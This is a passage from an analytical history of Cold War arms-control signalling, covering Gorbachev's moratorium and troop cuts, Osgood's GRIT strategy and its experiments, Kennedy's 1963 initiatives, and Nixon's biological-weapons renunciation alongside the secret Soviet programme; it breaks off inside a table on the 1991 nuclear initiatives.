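On 28 July 1985, less than five months after he took office, Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons on 6 August. The halt would last until the end of the year, or longer if the United States also stopped. He renewed it several times and ended it only after an American test in February 1987. The United States carried out more than 20 tests in those 19 months or so.

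According to Bidgood and Revill, officials in Washington thought that the Soviet Union gave up very little by halting its tests. Some believed that it had rushed through an unusually large number of them just beforehand. Reagan told reporters that August that the Soviets had "finished their tests" and that a joint halt would stop the United States from catching up. The American programme to modernise nuclear weapons had begun in 1981 and was well under way, while the Soviet one had begun in the late 1970s and had slowed. To American officials, the moratorium was like half the concession in the worked example, which an aggressive government would also have been happy to offer.

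Some of them also suspected that Gorbachev wanted to hold back the Strategic Defense Initiative. They may have been partly right. A Soviet paper written before the 1986 Reykjavik summit explained how limits on testing could restrict American work on directed-energy weapons and weapons in space. But the paper does not show that this was his main reason for the moratorium in 1985, and few documents from that year about its origins are known.

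Memories of an earlier moratorium added to American distrust. Nikita Khrushchev had started one in 1958, and three years later the Soviet Union abruptly resumed testing. Jack Matlock, Reagan's adviser on the Soviet Union and later his ambassador in Moscow, recalled that many of his colleagues were determined "never to be taken in again". They were especially wary of a halt with no means of verification.

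Gorbachev's timing did not help either. He announced the moratorium publicly a day after writing to Reagan, which Matlock described as the usual Soviet procedure when Moscow expected no agreement. The Americans behaved similarly, hurrying to invite Soviet experts to watch a test in Nevada so that they could publicise their offer before Gorbachev announced his. The Soviet news agency TASS dismissed the invitation as a distraction.

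Reagan's diaries suggest that he saw Gorbachev's testing moratorium mostly as propaganda. They are stronger evidence that it failed to reassure him than Washington's refusal to stop testing, which does not by itself show that the moratorium reassured nobody. In December 1985 Reagan concluded that the United States would have to keep testing for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for its security, and he could have held that view even if he had trusted Gorbachev completely.

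Bidgood and Revill think that the moratorium helped revive talks about testing. American and Soviet scientists measured each other's explosions in 1988, and in 1990 the two countries ratified two older treaties limiting the size of tests. Both steps depended on better verification and did not require the Americans to view Soviet aims more favorably.

### The missile treaty and Afghanistan

In December 1987 Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty was negotiated, not unilateral, but the Soviet Union destroyed about 1,850 missiles under it and the United States about 850. Gorbachev had also stopped making a deal conditional on limits to missile defence, and had agreed to include the SS-23, a missile his generals wanted to keep. Kydd considers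 the treaty the "first important costly signal" that Soviet aims had changed.

It is unclear how much an aggressive Soviet government would have minded signing the INF Treaty. Such a government would have lost missiles that could threaten every capital in Western Europe. But the treaty also removed the American Pershing II missiles, which could strike Soviet territory within minutes, while none of the Soviet missiles it eliminated could reach most of the United States. The treaty also left the Soviet army in Central Europe in place. A Soviet leader who still hoped to intimidate Western Europe might have thought the exchange worth making.

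The treaty reassured Reagan's successors less than Kydd's description might suggest. Evangelista notes in *Explaining the Cold War's end* that Bush, then vice president, and James Baker, later his secretary of state, were unenthusiastic about it. They seemed more concerned with ensuring that it did not stop the United States from modernising its shorter-range nuclear weapons and placing them in West Germany.

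Soviet troops began withdrawing from Afghanistan in May 1988 and finished in February 1989. The 1979 invasion had done more than almost anything else to destroy Western trust, so leaving removed a major grievance. But the troops had fought there for over eight years without winning, and an aggressive government might also have withdrawn, so the withdrawal was weak evidence of peaceful aims. Staying would have been much stronger evidence against them, because a leader who claimed to have given up expansion could hardly have continued the war.

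### The speech at the United Nations

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by half a million troops and withdraw much of its offensive equipment from Europe, and he asked for nothing in return. He also said that the countries of Eastern Europe should have "freedom of choice" about their political systems. This meant abandoning the Brezhnev Doctrine, by which Moscow had claimed the right to invade its allies to keep them communist.

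These cuts fit Kydd's idea of a costly signal better than anything Gorbachev had done before. An aggressive government would have needed tanks and forward bases to attack Western Europe quickly, and the threat of invasion to keep its own allies obedient. A government that wanted only security could manage with fewer tanks and bases.

The choice of weapons to withdraw mattered as well as the number of troops. Evangelista compares the cuts with Khrushchev's in the second half of the 1950s, which Gorbachev's advisers cited as a precedent. Khrushchev reduced his army while building up nuclear missiles and threatening the West over Berlin. Gorbachev, by contrast, wanted to reduce the nuclear danger as well as the number of troops. He chose to withdraw tanks and self-propelled artillery because NATO might have used nuclear weapons to stop a Soviet armoured offensive.

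The speech impressed some Western soldiers who had spent their careers preparing for that offensive. General Andrew Goodpaster, a former supreme commander of NATO, called the reductions "the most significant step since NATO was founded". Reagan and Shultz left office the following month believing that the Cold War was over.

Bush had seen the same events from inside the administration and was not convinced. When he became president, he ordered a review of policy towards the Soviet Union, which delayed better relations for nearly a year. According to Evangelista, Bush changed his mind only at a summit in Malta in December 1989, when Gorbachev told him that "we don't consider you an enemy anymore". Gorbachev could have said this without meaning it, but the Berlin Wall had fallen less than a month earlier and he had not sent in troops to save the East German government. Bush therefore had good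 evidence that Gorbachev had meant what he said at the United Nations. Some members of his administration were not convinced until Germany reunified in 1990 or until Moscow cooperated in the war against Iraq.

We would expect such differences if officials began with different amounts of trust. In the earlier example, every security-seeking state and 3 in 10 aggressive ones would make the concession. Seeing it made would raise one official's trust from 0.4 to 0.69, but a sceptic's only from 0.1 to 0.27. A second concession of the same kind would raise the sceptic's trust to 0.55 and a third to 0.80, provided that an aggressive state was no more likely to make a concession after having already made one. Charles Osgood's plan for a series of small concessions, GRIT, relies on a similar build-up of trust.

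### Could he have afforded anything else?

Economic pressure may have forced Gorbachev to cut his forces. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) argue in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* that this pressure on Soviet foreign policy in the 1980s was much greater than most earlier accounts had assumed. The Soviet Union was declining relative to its rivals, and changes in how the world economy organised production gave it further reasons to retreat and open up to the West. Brooks and Wohlforth think many of the new ideas that other scholars credit with ending the Cold War were largely a response to this pressure.

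Brooks and Wohlforth set out to explain Soviet policy rather than American trust, but their argument matters for judging how much the cuts could reveal about Soviet aims. If the economy would have forced even an aggressive leader to shrink the army, a smaller army is poor evidence of peaceful aims. In the worked example, if 8 in 10 aggressive states would have given up the weapon anyway, trust rises only from 0.4 to 0.45. The cuts could still make the West safer, because an army with fewer tanks in Central Europe can do less harm whatever its government wants.

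Robert Gates, then deputy director of the CIA, made the most suspicious version of the economic argument. In a 1987 assessment he wrote that Gorbachev wanted "a prolonged breathing space" in which to modernise the economy and then increase Soviet military power. He was still arguing this in October 1988, two months before Gorbachev's speech at the United Nations. On this view the Soviet Union expected its power to rise again, and Yoder thinks good behaviour is least convincing when it comes from a state with that expectation.

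Evangelista looked for evidence of such a plan. If Soviet commanders had wanted a breathing space, some of them should have argued for cuts in the short term. Western analysts in the 1980s thought Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the general staff, had done so. Memoirs and internal documents later showed that Ogarkov lost his post partly because he demanded immediate increases in spending on advanced weapons.

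William Odom, a retired American general and historian of the Soviet army, found nine former officers who told him in 1995 that they had favoured significant cuts. One was Marshal Yevgenii Shaposhnikov, the last Soviet defence minister. When Evangelista had asked Shaposhnikov about this some months earlier, he replied with a joke that militarists and generals' wives have a common enemy in disarmament and détente.

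The career of Dmitrii Yazov is better evidence than the interviews or the joke, neither of which proves much. In 1987 Gorbachev passed over more senior officers to make him defence minister, apparently taking him for a reformer, and Yazov went on to oppose his disarmament plans. Any general who wanted to cut the budget could have won Gorbachev's favour by saying so, but hardly any seem to have tried.

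This makes a military plan for a breathing space unlikely, but it does not rule out economic need. But Soviet leaders had worried about the economy for decades, and most had not responded by giving up Eastern Europe. Brooks and Wohlforth have replied in later work that they are trying to explain the general direction of Soviet policy, not each decision. That is fair, but Western officials had to judge the individual decisions. Economic pressure explains a smaller army fairly well. It does not explain as well why Gorbachev removed the most offensive weapons first, or why he let his allies choose their own governments. The political scientist Andrew Bennett thinks the inefficiency of central planning did the most damage to the Soviet economy, with military spending a distant second and subsidies to the allies a distant third. If he is right, letting the allies go would have saved comparatively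 little.

*Power, interests and trust* (Forsberg, 1999) also tries to explain Gorbachev's choices, but in terms of growing trust. The two accounts can be combined. A weak economy gave Gorbachev a reason to retreat, and retreat would seem safer to him if he trusted the West not to exploit it.

### Reforms at home

Several of the Americans who dealt most closely with Moscow began to change their minds before the large military concessions, often citing domestic reforms as the reason. In December 1986 Gorbachev allowed Andrei Sakharov, the country's best-known dissident, to return from internal exile. Shultz later wrote that the release had impressed "some of Gorbachev's most severe skeptics". Over the next two years the Soviet government relaxed censorship, legalized some private business, and let many more Soviet Jews emigrate.

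Matlock thought human rights had mattered more to Shultz than anything else. In his account, Shultz came to feel that he and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had compatible goals largely because Shevardnadze began trying to change the Soviet system instead of just granting an occasional exit visa. Matlock was "electrified" in May 1988 when he read the Communist Party's proposals for political reform, and he told Reagan the next day that the Soviet Union would never be the same. A few days later, in Moscow, Reagan said that his description of the country as an "evil empire" belonged to "another time, another era". He said this after the INF Treaty but six months before Gorbachev announced the troop cuts.

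Domestic reforms can reassure a rival without requiring an honest state to make a sacrifice. A government that destroys its missiles is worse off if its rival keeps building them, but most of the benefits and trouble that come from freeing a dissident or allowing a critical film don't depend on what the rival does. So a leader who wants reform for its own sake can take large steps without first having to trust anyone abroad. In the terms of the worked example, a reformer gave up little or nothing by taking these steps, while a hard-line communist would have given up a great deal because the reforms threatened the party's control.

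The reforms could reassure foreigners only if they revealed something about Soviet foreign policy, and how a government acts at home is only loosely linked to how it acts abroad. Many governments mistreat their citizens but threaten no other country. During the Cold War, American officials also warmed to dictators who crushed local communists, so they may have been looking for sympathy with American aims as much as for liberal reforms. The effect of the reforms is also hard to separate from that of the arms talks. When Shultz visited Moscow in April 1987, for example, he and Gorbachev discussed both the Soviet economy and the missiles.

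Shultz and Matlock also favoured better relations, and in their memoirs they had reason to describe their growing trust as well founded. But the sceptics paid attention to domestic politics too. The CIA's senior analyst of Soviet affairs recalled that until the summer of 1988 one could still argue that the Soviet Union would drift back to the ways of the Brezhnev years. He thought that became impossible after the party conference in June and the removal of several conservatives from high office in September. Gates had not yet accepted this in October, when he said that "the dictatorship of the Communist party remains untouched and untouchable". As Evangelista points out, the conference had already agreed to competitive elections open to candidates from outside the party.

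## A series of small steps: GRIT and Kennedy's initiatives of 1963

Some American officials came to trust Gorbachev only after a string of concessions. A quarter of a century earlier, in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the University of Illinois psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed that a state plan such a string from the start. He called the idea Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction, or GRIT. He was writing for the United States, then much the stronger of the two nuclear powers. In the summer of 1963, President Kennedy took several steps that looked much like those Osgood had recommended.

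### Osgood's rules

Osgood started from the spiral model, in which each side's threats provoke new threats from the other. He thought friendly acts might similarly set off "an arms race in reverse". Horowitz, in *Unilateral Initiatives*, quotes Mulford Sibley, who saw the build-up as the result of many unilateral acts and asked whether unilateral acts for peace could work as well.

Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a Pacific Northwest magazine, reprints six of Osgood's rules. The initiating state announces each step publicly before taking it, explains that it is part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invites the rival to respond "in some form". It continues for a considerable time, even if the rival does not reciprocate at first and even if trouble breaks out elsewhere. It takes greater risks only as the rival reciprocates. The steps should cover different regions and fields, such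 as science and trade as well as arms, and the rival should not be able to guess the next one before it is announced. The state must also be sincere, because Osgood thought allies and enemies would soon notice if it was not.

If a state announces a step in advance, its rival can check whether it keeps its promise. An open invitation to reciprocate lets the rival choose a concession it can accept and respond without appearing to have obeyed a demand. Osgood wanted the initiating state to keep enough nuclear weapons to retaliate and to resist attempts to exploit its restraint. Bidgood, in a pandemic-era article on GRIT, notes that Osgood's revised list of ten criteria, published in 1980, put much more emphasis on protecting the initiator if the other side took advantage.

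### Tit-for-tat and the single large concession

A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round of a game and then copies the other player's previous move. If two such players are cooperating and one mistakes a friendly move for a hostile one, it retaliates in the next round, the other then copies the retaliation, and they go on punishing each other in turn. A state following GRIT would break this cycle by going ahead with its next announced step.

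Governments often misread each other. Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff, in *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying*, cite work by Jonathan Bendor and others which found that cooperation becomes harder when the players cannot see each other's moves clearly. They conclude that a government then needs a more generous policy than pure tit-for-tat. But a rival that expects the concessions to continue can accept each one and give nothing back, so Osgood wanted the early ones to be small.

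A state that gives up a weapon in stages also risks less at each step. In the worked example for Gorbachev, an honest state lost 3 by giving up a whole weapon. With five equal stages, it would lose only 0.6 in the first and could stop if the rival took advantage.

But small steps reveal less about a state's aims, because an aggressive state can take them too without giving up much. In the same example, trust started at 0.4 and had to reach two thirds. Suppose every security-seeking rival would take a certain small step, and so would 8 in 10 aggressive ones. Under Bayes' rule, each step multiplies the odds that the rival is security-seeking by 1/0.8, or 1.25. The odds start at 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, and have to reach 2. Four steps bring them to 1.63 and five to 2.03, so the government needs to see five. A large concession that only 3 in 10 aggressive states would make is enough by itself.

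The government learns nothing new from the last four steps, however, if the same 8 in 10 aggressive states would take all five because they have decided to behave well until something worth seizing comes along. Bidgood cites a similar objection by Nicholas Wheeler, who points out that GRIT does not guarantee that states will prove trustworthy on higher-stakes issues. He adds that the temptation to behave opportunistically grows with each round.

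Osgood's rule about increasing the risk partly answers Wheeler. If later steps are riskier, fewer aggressive states will be willing to take them, so the government watching will learn more from them. But by then the steps are no longer small, and the initiating state faces much of the danger it was trying to avoid.

### GRIT in the laboratory

Psychologists tested GRIT with repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which a player always scores higher in a single round by refusing to cooperate. Svenn Lindskold of Ohio University, who reviewed this research in 1978, also ran some of the experiments.

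In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, Lindskold and Collins (1978) had 32 groups and 32 individuals each play 30 rounds against an opponent programmed with one of four strategies. The GRIT opponent made a general statement of its intentions, announced specific moves and sometimes retaliated when the player exploited it. A second opponent used its announcements to deceive. A third played tit-for-tat without announcing anything, and a fourth cooperated half the time.

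Groups and individuals both cooperated more with the GRIT opponent than with any of the others. In the last ten rounds, all four opponents cooperated every time without announcing it, and the difference disappeared towards the end. This suggests that steady cooperation eventually leads most players to cooperate, whatever their opponent did earlier, and that they do so sooner with GRIT.

The experiment does not show which part of GRIT produced the effect. Only the GRIT opponent, not the tit-for-tat one, announced its moves, so the announcements may have made the difference rather than the willingness to go on cooperating. The deceitful opponent shows only that talk without honest behaviour is not enough. A comparison with a tit-for-tat opponent that announced its moves honestly would have helped to separate the effect of the announcements from that of continued cooperation.

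Lindskold (1979), in *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction*, tested whether GRIT still works when a player can see a concession and then exploit it. The 96 players, half of them women, faced a programmed opponent that cooperated half the time for the first ten rounds. For the next ten, it either continued in the same way or switched to GRIT, announcing conciliatory moves, making them and sometimes retaliating. It then cooperated in all of the last ten. Players chose before the opponent, at the same time or after it. Those who chose after it could exploit it most easily, but they still cooperated more with GRIT than with the 50 per cent strategy. Players who had faced GRIT also continued to cooperate more in the last ten rounds, when the opponent no longer punished exploitation.

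Games like these can show that people often respond well to a conciliatory opponent even when they could profit by exploiting it. That is evidence against the strong version of the deterrence model, in which concessions regularly invite exploitation. But the players, like the students in Yoder and Haynes's experiment, risked very little, and they had no generals, allies or voters to answer to. The experiments also counted cooperative moves, which a player can make without trusting the opponent. GRIT's success in the laboratory makes it reasonable to try the method on states, but gives little indication of how often the method will succeed.

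### The summer of 1963

On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University in Washington, Kennedy said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. "We will not be the first to resume," he promised, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech. He offered the pledge as proof of American good faith.

Clinton St. Quarterly recounts that Soviet concessions followed quickly. Five days later, Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The Soviet Union also agreed not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere while the two sides negotiated a treaty. Within ten days of the speech, the two governments had agreed to set up the hotline, a direct link between Washington and Moscow for use in a crisis.

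In July Khrushchev signalled that he would accept a treaty that left out underground tests. Western governments had long favoured this as an alternative to a complete ban, according to ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty LTBT* (2016), an account based on interviews with American diplomats. Talks between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened in Moscow on 15 July, and on 5 August the three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. In October Kennedy approved the sale of American wheat to the Soviet Union, which had had a poor harvest.

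The sociologist Amitai Etzioni studied this sequence in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967) as a real-world test of whether unilateral gestures can reduce tension. He judged the test a success because the Soviet Union matched the American steps in proportion, at least in the short run. He also thought it ended because it had worked too well. Soviet leaders began to offer initiatives of their own, which Washington had to match or damage the improved relations, and the American government feared that "it could lose control of the experiment." West Germany and other allies objected more and more bitterly, and with an election coming in 1964, the administration did not seem to want further accommodation.

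Kennedy did not follow Osgood's rules very closely. He did announce his step publicly, and the measures that summer and autumn did cover tests, communications and trade. But his pledge would lapse if another state tested, whereas Osgood wanted a state to continue for some time whatever its rival did. Kennedy also did not take greater risks as the Soviet Union responded. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT, and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. A copy of Osgood's book is listed in Kennedy's papers, as Bidgood notes, but a man from Ann Arbor, Michigan, had sent it in, and the listing does not show that Kennedy read it.

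The concessions also required little sacrifice. The United States had not carried out an atmospheric test since November 1962, could go on testing underground, and kept its large lead in long-range nuclear weapons. Khrushchev gave up bombers when both countries were already relying more on missiles. The hotline was useful to both governments and required neither to give up any weapons, and the wheat sale suited American farmers. An aggressive government could have done almost all of this, so the steps were poor evidence of peaceful aims on either side.

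If Khrushchev was reassured anyway, he may have been responding to the tone of the speech, in which Kennedy asked Americans to reconsider their own attitude to the Soviet Union. Or he may have already wanted an agreement.

### What the missile crisis had already changed

In October 1962, eight months before the speech, the two governments came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The crisis gave both Kennedy and Khrushchev strong reasons to avoid another one, and this may explain the thaw better than the June speech does.

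Khrushchev's letters support this view. In December 1962 he wrote to Kennedy that the time had come to end nuclear tests, and offered to allow two or three inspections a year on Soviet soil. The American government wanted more, and the talks stalled. Kennedy announced in the American University speech that he, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had already agreed to hold test-ban talks in Moscow. Khrushchev's agreement therefore cannot have been a response to the speech. The crisis had made the need for a hotline obvious, because messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive.

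But the crisis does not explain why agreement came in July 1963 and not earlier. The two sides were still arguing about inspections in the months after it. Khrushchev removed that obstacle only after the speech, by accepting a treaty that covered the kinds of test each side could largely detect from outside the other's territory. He had other reasons to act that summer, including a worsening quarrel with China. American motives were also mixed. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that Washington's position on a test ban reflected world opinion, pressure from allies and worry about the spread of nuclear weapons.

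The best evidence of Khrushchev's view comes from his meetings with Averell Harriman, who led the American delegation. On 26 July, the day after the negotiators initialled the treaty, he told Harriman that the speech was the "best statement made by any President since Roosevelt" and that he hoped Kennedy would build on it. Khrushchev said this in private and did not need to single out the speech, but he had a reason to be generous because he hoped to influence Kennedy. His letter to Kennedy that day, reprinted in HistoryCentral's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, was just as warm, but much of it was courtesy, such as calling Harriman an old friend and sending greetings to Kennedy's wife and mother.

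Khrushchev's requests are more informative than his compliments. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* records that when the talks opened, he wanted the delegations to prepare agreements on a test ban, a non-aggression pact, disarmament and a German peace treaty. He joked that they might settle the whole list before dinner. On 26 July he said publicly that the test ban did not end the arms race and could not by itself "avert the danger of war", according to a press report reposted as Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev Sees Possible End to Cold War*. He also wanted the non-aggression pact. He may have wanted it because he still feared the United States, or because he felt safer and saw a chance to settle Germany on his own terms.

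Khrushchev clearly liked the speech, and he probably thought that Kennedy had become easier to deal with. His remarks to Harriman are not enough to show that he had also become less afraid of American power. A historian would need records of what he told his own colleagues before and after June 1963. But he told Harriman that the positions in the speech were "good and strong", so it is hard to argue that he saw it as a sign of weakness.

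### Do rivals return cooperative acts?

The events of 1963 are a single case, and researchers have looked for a broader pattern in event data. Coders use news reports to list what one government did to another and score each act on a scale from hostile to friendly. A researcher can then calculate net cooperation for each month by subtracting the weighted total of hostile acts from the weighted total of cooperative ones.

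Schneider and colleagues did this for all 504 months from 1948 to 1989. When American behaviour towards the Soviet Union was one point more cooperative, Soviet behaviour was about a quarter of a point more cooperative in the same month, after controlling for recent Soviet behaviour. This supports earlier studies, including *Three-Way Street* (1990) by Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman, which also found that the superpowers tended to reciprocate each other's behaviour.

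The link was clear under Truman, Eisenhower, Nixon, Ford and Reagan. Under Kennedy it was larger than under most presidents, at about 0.4 of a point, but the estimate covered only 35 months and was too imprecise to rule out chance. Under Johnson the link was close to zero.

Reciprocity in this sense covers hostile acts as well as friendly ones, so a month of mutual threats counts towards it as much as a month of concessions. A summit or a treaty also raises both governments' scores at once, without either having moved first. The figures therefore show that the two powers' behaviour improved and worsened together, but they are weaker evidence that one state can start an improvement by itself. That claim is also open to some doubt, because Michael McGinnis and John Williams, in a study that Schneider and colleagues cite, found that the relationship held fairly steady after one-sided policy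 changes and other shocks from 1948 to 1978.

Goldstein and Freeman were more hopeful. They simulated the effects of cooperative gestures among the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and found that a version of GRIT in which cooperation grew steadily did better than tit-for-tat or any other strategy they tried. They thought Gorbachev had followed a "super-version" of GRIT, and they judged the effects of his 1985 test moratorium favourably.

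Schneider and colleagues tested that claim and found no support for it. Soviet behaviour became more cooperative as soon as Gorbachev took power and stayed that way, but cooperation did not increase further in the months when he announced major unilateral steps. They suggest that Soviet hostility obscured the steps, partly because Moscow accused Reagan of inflexibility when he rejected them, and partly because Soviet hardliners and reformers were sending conflicting signals.

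An important limit of this test is that Schneider and colleagues measured Soviet behaviour towards the United States, whereas GRIT is meant to change the behaviour of the other side, in this case the United States. They found that the Soviet Union was no friendlier overall in the months of the initiatives than in other months under Gorbachev. This does not show how American officials reacted or whether they became less afraid. They also accept that their data may miss tacit bargaining, in which states respond to each other without any formal exchange.

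Some scholars doubt that Gorbachev was following GRIT. Alexander George thought the test moratorium was too conditional to count, an objection that also applies to Kennedy's pledge. Stephen Meyer wrote in 1988 that Gorbachev's defence policy had "emerged piecemeal rather than as a single master blueprint", which is close to Bundy's description of Kennedy in 1963. A rival can respond to an improvised step as readily as to a planned one, but Osgood wanted governments to announce each step as part of a deliberate policy, which an improvising leader does not have.

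## Matching a concession without believing it: the US renunciations of 1969 and 1991

The Soviet Union matched several of Kennedy's steps in 1963, but nobody can be sure that Khrushchev had become less afraid. Two later American initiatives are better documented. In November 1969 President Nixon gave up biological weapons, and two and a half years later the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush gave up most of America's tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for use on or near a battlefield, and Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later.

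But the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme when it signed the treaty, and in 1991 many senior Soviet officials doubted that Bush's offer was genuine.

### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would limit its research to defence, and would dispose of its stocks. He also backed a British proposal for a treaty and said he hoped other nations would follow. The announcement did not settle policy on toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce. According to Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, Nixon ended military toxin research several months later because of one biologist, Matthew Meselson.

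Biological weapons were easy for the United States to give up. Bidgood and Revill recount that Nixon's science advisers told him the weapons acted slowly and unpredictably, deteriorated in storage and added little to deterrence. The National Security Council judged their value for retaliation "not great". The United States had a large and more reliable nuclear arsenal, and it kept its chemical weapons because officials thought they helped deter an attack.

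Nixon was also under pressure at home and abroad. American forces were using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam, and 5,000 scientists had signed a petition to end herbicide use and review the whole policy. Open-air tests of the nerve agent VX had caused a public outcry. At the United Nations, non-aligned countries had drafted a resolution that treated tear gas and herbicides as banned weapons. Wright sees the decision partly as a compromise in which Nixon gave up the weapons with the least military use and kept the chemicals he wanted for Vietnam. American officials also worried that poorer countries could easily acquire biological weapons, so a general ban would suit a country that already had nuclear weapons.

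The renunciation was a weak signal by Kydd's standard, because an aggressive United States would have lost almost as little by it as a peaceful one. Soviet officials also had some reason to find it odd, because American tests on land and at sea had recently shown that biological weapons could work on a large scale. Soviet intelligence knew about the tests in the Pacific.

The Nixon administration tried to show that it had kept its word. It destroyed its stocks and converted its facilities, mostly from July 1971, in front of American and foreign journalists. It also invited the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, to see former weapons laboratories that were becoming a cancer research centre. He came with three colleagues in August 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) cites a *Science*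 reporter who noted that the conversion had hardly begun and that the visitors saw a building much as the army had left it. Even a finished conversion could not have proved that nobody was doing the same research elsewhere, and limits on software face the same difficulty.

### A treaty and a secret programme

The Soviet Union at first opposed a separate treaty on biological weapons and wanted one that covered chemical weapons too. American diplomats noticed signs of a change in August 1970, and in March 1971 Moscow submitted a draft on biological weapons and toxins alone. In August 1971 the two governments submitted identical texts, and in April 1972 they signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, notes that their text left out two parts of the original British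 draft: on-site verification and a ban on research.

Both governments had reasons to sign the convention that had little to do with biological weapons. They saw it largely as a step towards agreements on nuclear weapons, the first of which they signed a month later. Bidgood and Revill add that the Soviet Union's quarrel with China and the cost of the arms race made better relations with Washington more attractive. Nixon was privately dismissive of the convention.

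At the end of 1971, with the treaty text almost settled, the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion of its own biological weapons programme. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts nearly 50 institutes and factories working under civilian cover and five military ones. Their scientists used new genetic engineering techniques to make anthrax and plague bacteria that antibiotics could not kill. In 1975 the Soviet government declared that it possessed no biological weapons. Western governments learned the programme's true scale only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

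Zilinskas, who interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists with his co-author Milton Leitenberg, traces the expansion mainly to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov was a gifted biochemist who advised the Politburo on science. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up and knew that the military had it. He reportedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, needed a reason to continue it, because some colleagues in the Defence Ministry thought it useless now that the Soviet Union had so many nuclear weapons.

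### Whether Soviet officers believed Nixon

All the weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended briefings at which the KGB claimed that the United States was still developing biological weapons. The interviews are good evidence of what the KGB told people but poor evidence of what it believed. The briefers never offered proof, according to CISSM's 2013 slides on the research, and some listeners took the briefings as a crude appeal to patriotism. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme had closed, but would not necessarily have told the officers below them.

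Sergei Rogov, who directed a Moscow institute that studied the United States, said years later that the Soviet military would not have believed the Americans whatever proof they offered. He knew many of the people involved, but he was a civilian speaking from memory. In 1977 two retired Soviet generals wrote in an American magazine that the United States had long been working on "genetic weapons". Both of their examples came from the 1960s, so the article is weak evidence of whether they thought Nixon had kept his promise.

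The claim that the Americans were cheating was also useful to Smirnov. He probably argued that they had moved the work to universities and private companies, so the Soviet Union could not safely stop its own. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, and few Soviet leaders could check its reports.

Many scientists and middle-ranking officers quite likely believed the American programme had survived. The few leaders who approved the expansion may have believed this too, but there is no direct evidence that they did. They may equally have believed Nixon and seen a chance to get ahead. The CISSM slides list this among the possible motives, citing Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected to the United States.

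If Soviet leaders disbelieved Nixon, his renunciation failed to reassure them, but if they believed him and expanded the programme to exploit his restraint, they behaved as the deterrence model predicts. Ovchinnikov's lobbying suggests that American policy may have mattered less than either account implies. He needed a frightening rival to win funding, and could have found one whatever Nixon did.

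### The American deception

American intelligence may have made the disbelief worse. In *Polyakov's Run*, the historian and former diplomat Garthoff (2000) asked whether it had been too clever in deceiving the Soviets. According to the CISSM slides, the FBI and the army fed Moscow false information about American chemical and biological weapons from the mid-1960s, partly through Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer secretly working for the United States. After Nixon's announcement, they also claimed that the United States was keeping a hidden offensive programme.

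While the president was saying publicly that the United States had given up biological weapons, part of his government was telling Moscow the opposite. The White House seems not to have known. In mid-1971 the FBI described the operation to State Department officials, one of whom alerted the National Security Council, and the operation ended. Nobody has established whether the Americans sent Moscow a last message to correct the story.

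The false reports would have arrived while Soviet leaders were considering the expansion, but the evidence that the reports influenced them is weak. None of the available Politburo documents mention the deception, and neither do accounts of the scientists' 1971 proposal or the Central Committee's decision. None of the former Soviet scientists had heard of it. These gaps do not prove that the deception had no effect, because the Soviet documents from the time are still classified and the scientists had no access to top-level decisions.

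Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the FBI's deception "a horrendous mistake". But according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, they claim only that it may have reinforced a belief that Soviet officials already held. The evidence does not support a stronger claim. Given how the KGB and military intelligence reported on the United States, many Soviet officers would probably have doubted Nixon even without the deception.

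The belief, or the excuse, lasted more than 20 years after Nixon's announcement. On 15 May 1990 Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, sent Gorbachev a memorandum about the Soviet programme. The National Security Archive has published a translation. According to the CISSM slides, Zaikov told Gorbachev that the Americans were doing the same thing.

### Bush and Gorbachev in the autumn of 1991

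On 27 September 1991, Bush announced a long list of nuclear cuts on television. He said the United States would make them whatever the Soviet Union did, but he also named the steps he hoped Moscow would take. Gorbachev answered on 5 October. The two announcements and a second round the following January became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. The table gives the main measures. START was a treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons that the two leaders had signed in July.

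| | United States, 27 September | Soviet Union, 5 October |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical weapons on land | Eliminate all ground-launched weapons | Eliminate artillery shells, mines and warheads for tactical missiles; withdraw air-defence warheads and eliminate some |
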